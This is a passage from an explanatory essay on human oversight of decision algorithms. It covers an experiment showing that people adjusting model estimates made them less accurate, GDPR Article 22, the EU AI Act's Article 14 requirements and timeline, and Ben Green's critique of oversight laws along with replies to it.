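Laws and company policies often let a person correct the algorithm without restriction, on the assumption that she will step in when it goes badly wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted American school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, the task Dietvorst and colleagues had used, with estimates from either a statistical model or an earlier participant. The researchers chose human estimates almost identical to the model's and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

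Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it as much as they liked. Participants chose the algorithm over the other person more often when they could adjust its estimate (73% of the time, compared with 66%). Being able to adjust it also made them more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but the predictions became slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles with adjustments and 17.4 without.

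The monitors intervened less when the estimates were far off. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. The changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the bad estimates and 11.3 for the rest. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

Participants had little chance of catching the model's large errors, because they saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. A large error usually meant that the student had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, which nobody could have seen from the profile. The experiment is good evidence that people can't find a model's errors by looking again at its inputs, but weak evidence about monitors who can get more information, for example by telephoning the school. The child-welfare workers could look up the correct records, and they investigated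 many of the cases with understated scores.

Participants still wanted humans to monitor algorithms that make important decisions. When asked how often, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average. They had received no feedback during the task, so they may not have known that monitoring had made their predictions worse.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

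Because of the word "solely", a company can avoid the article by having an employee approve each decision. European regulators have therefore advised that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to disagree. According to Green, under some guidance decisions should also count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test of meaningful review. If a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override it only 50 times. A reviewer who caught the same 50 errors but also reversed 100 correct predictions would look more independent, with 150 overrides, but would reduce the number of correct decisions from the model's 950 to 900.

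In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change from an early compromise draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed on their position in October 2026, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Until a new law passes, the existing Article 22 applies.

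Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it covers systems that only advise a person. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
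- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation"
- stop the system

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The article mentions the danger of relying on a system too much but not the danger of overriding it too often. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so overrides don't have to make predictions more accurate. A rule that the machine always has the last word would be hard to reconcile with the article. A strict cap on overrides might be too, since a person who has used them all can't reverse the next output. The article easily accommodates written reasons and scorekeeping. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight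 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has yet set a clear standard for when oversight is "effective".

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists compliance dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery.

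### Green's objection, and the replies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three kinds wrongly presume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most people can't tell good algorithmic advice from bad, explanations of the algorithm tend to make them trust it even when it is wrong, and training reduces their over-reliance without eliminating it. Agencies also adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

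He adds that oversight does harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Defenders of discretion want somebody to answer for each decision, but the officers blamed in this case had not chosen the system.

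One reply is that people sometimes do have the ability to override algorithms well. Lee and colleagues cite the Allegheny hotline and a randomised trial by Schechtman and colleagues of an algorithm that helped student advisers at Georgia State University. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on circumstances that the algorithm did not cover. Green acknowledges the first Allegheny study but sets it against a larger body of contrary evidence. Lee and colleagues and Green can both be right, because the successes come mostly from staff who had information the algorithm lacked, and many of the failures come from experiments in which people had no such information. Access to other information is therefore a more sensible legal requirement than a general power to override.

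Another reply is that oversight protects people in ways accuracy doesn't measure, such as by requiring someone to hear their appeals. Green partly accepts this and doesn't want to abolish oversight. But he points out that a right to human intervention after the decision puts the burden on the person harmed, who may not know about the right or be able to use it.

Kahneman and Green draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Kahneman would give the machine the last word. Green would have an agency improve or stop using any algorithm it doesn't trust without frequent overrides. He would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only where it has passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little discretion. He would rely on people alone where the algorithm is untrustworthy and the need for discretion is high. In between, people would decide by default, and the agency could add an algorithm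 only if research showed that it helped. Before using an algorithm, the agency would also have to publish its evidence, including tests of whether staff can oversee the algorithm, and get public approval.

Green's test is whether an algorithm improves human decisions. Most good algorithms would pass it on accuracy, because people usually do better with a model's help than without it, though they also usually do worse than the model alone. An agency could therefore satisfy the test while its staff's overrides made its predictions less accurate, and it would find out only if it also scored the model's original predictions.
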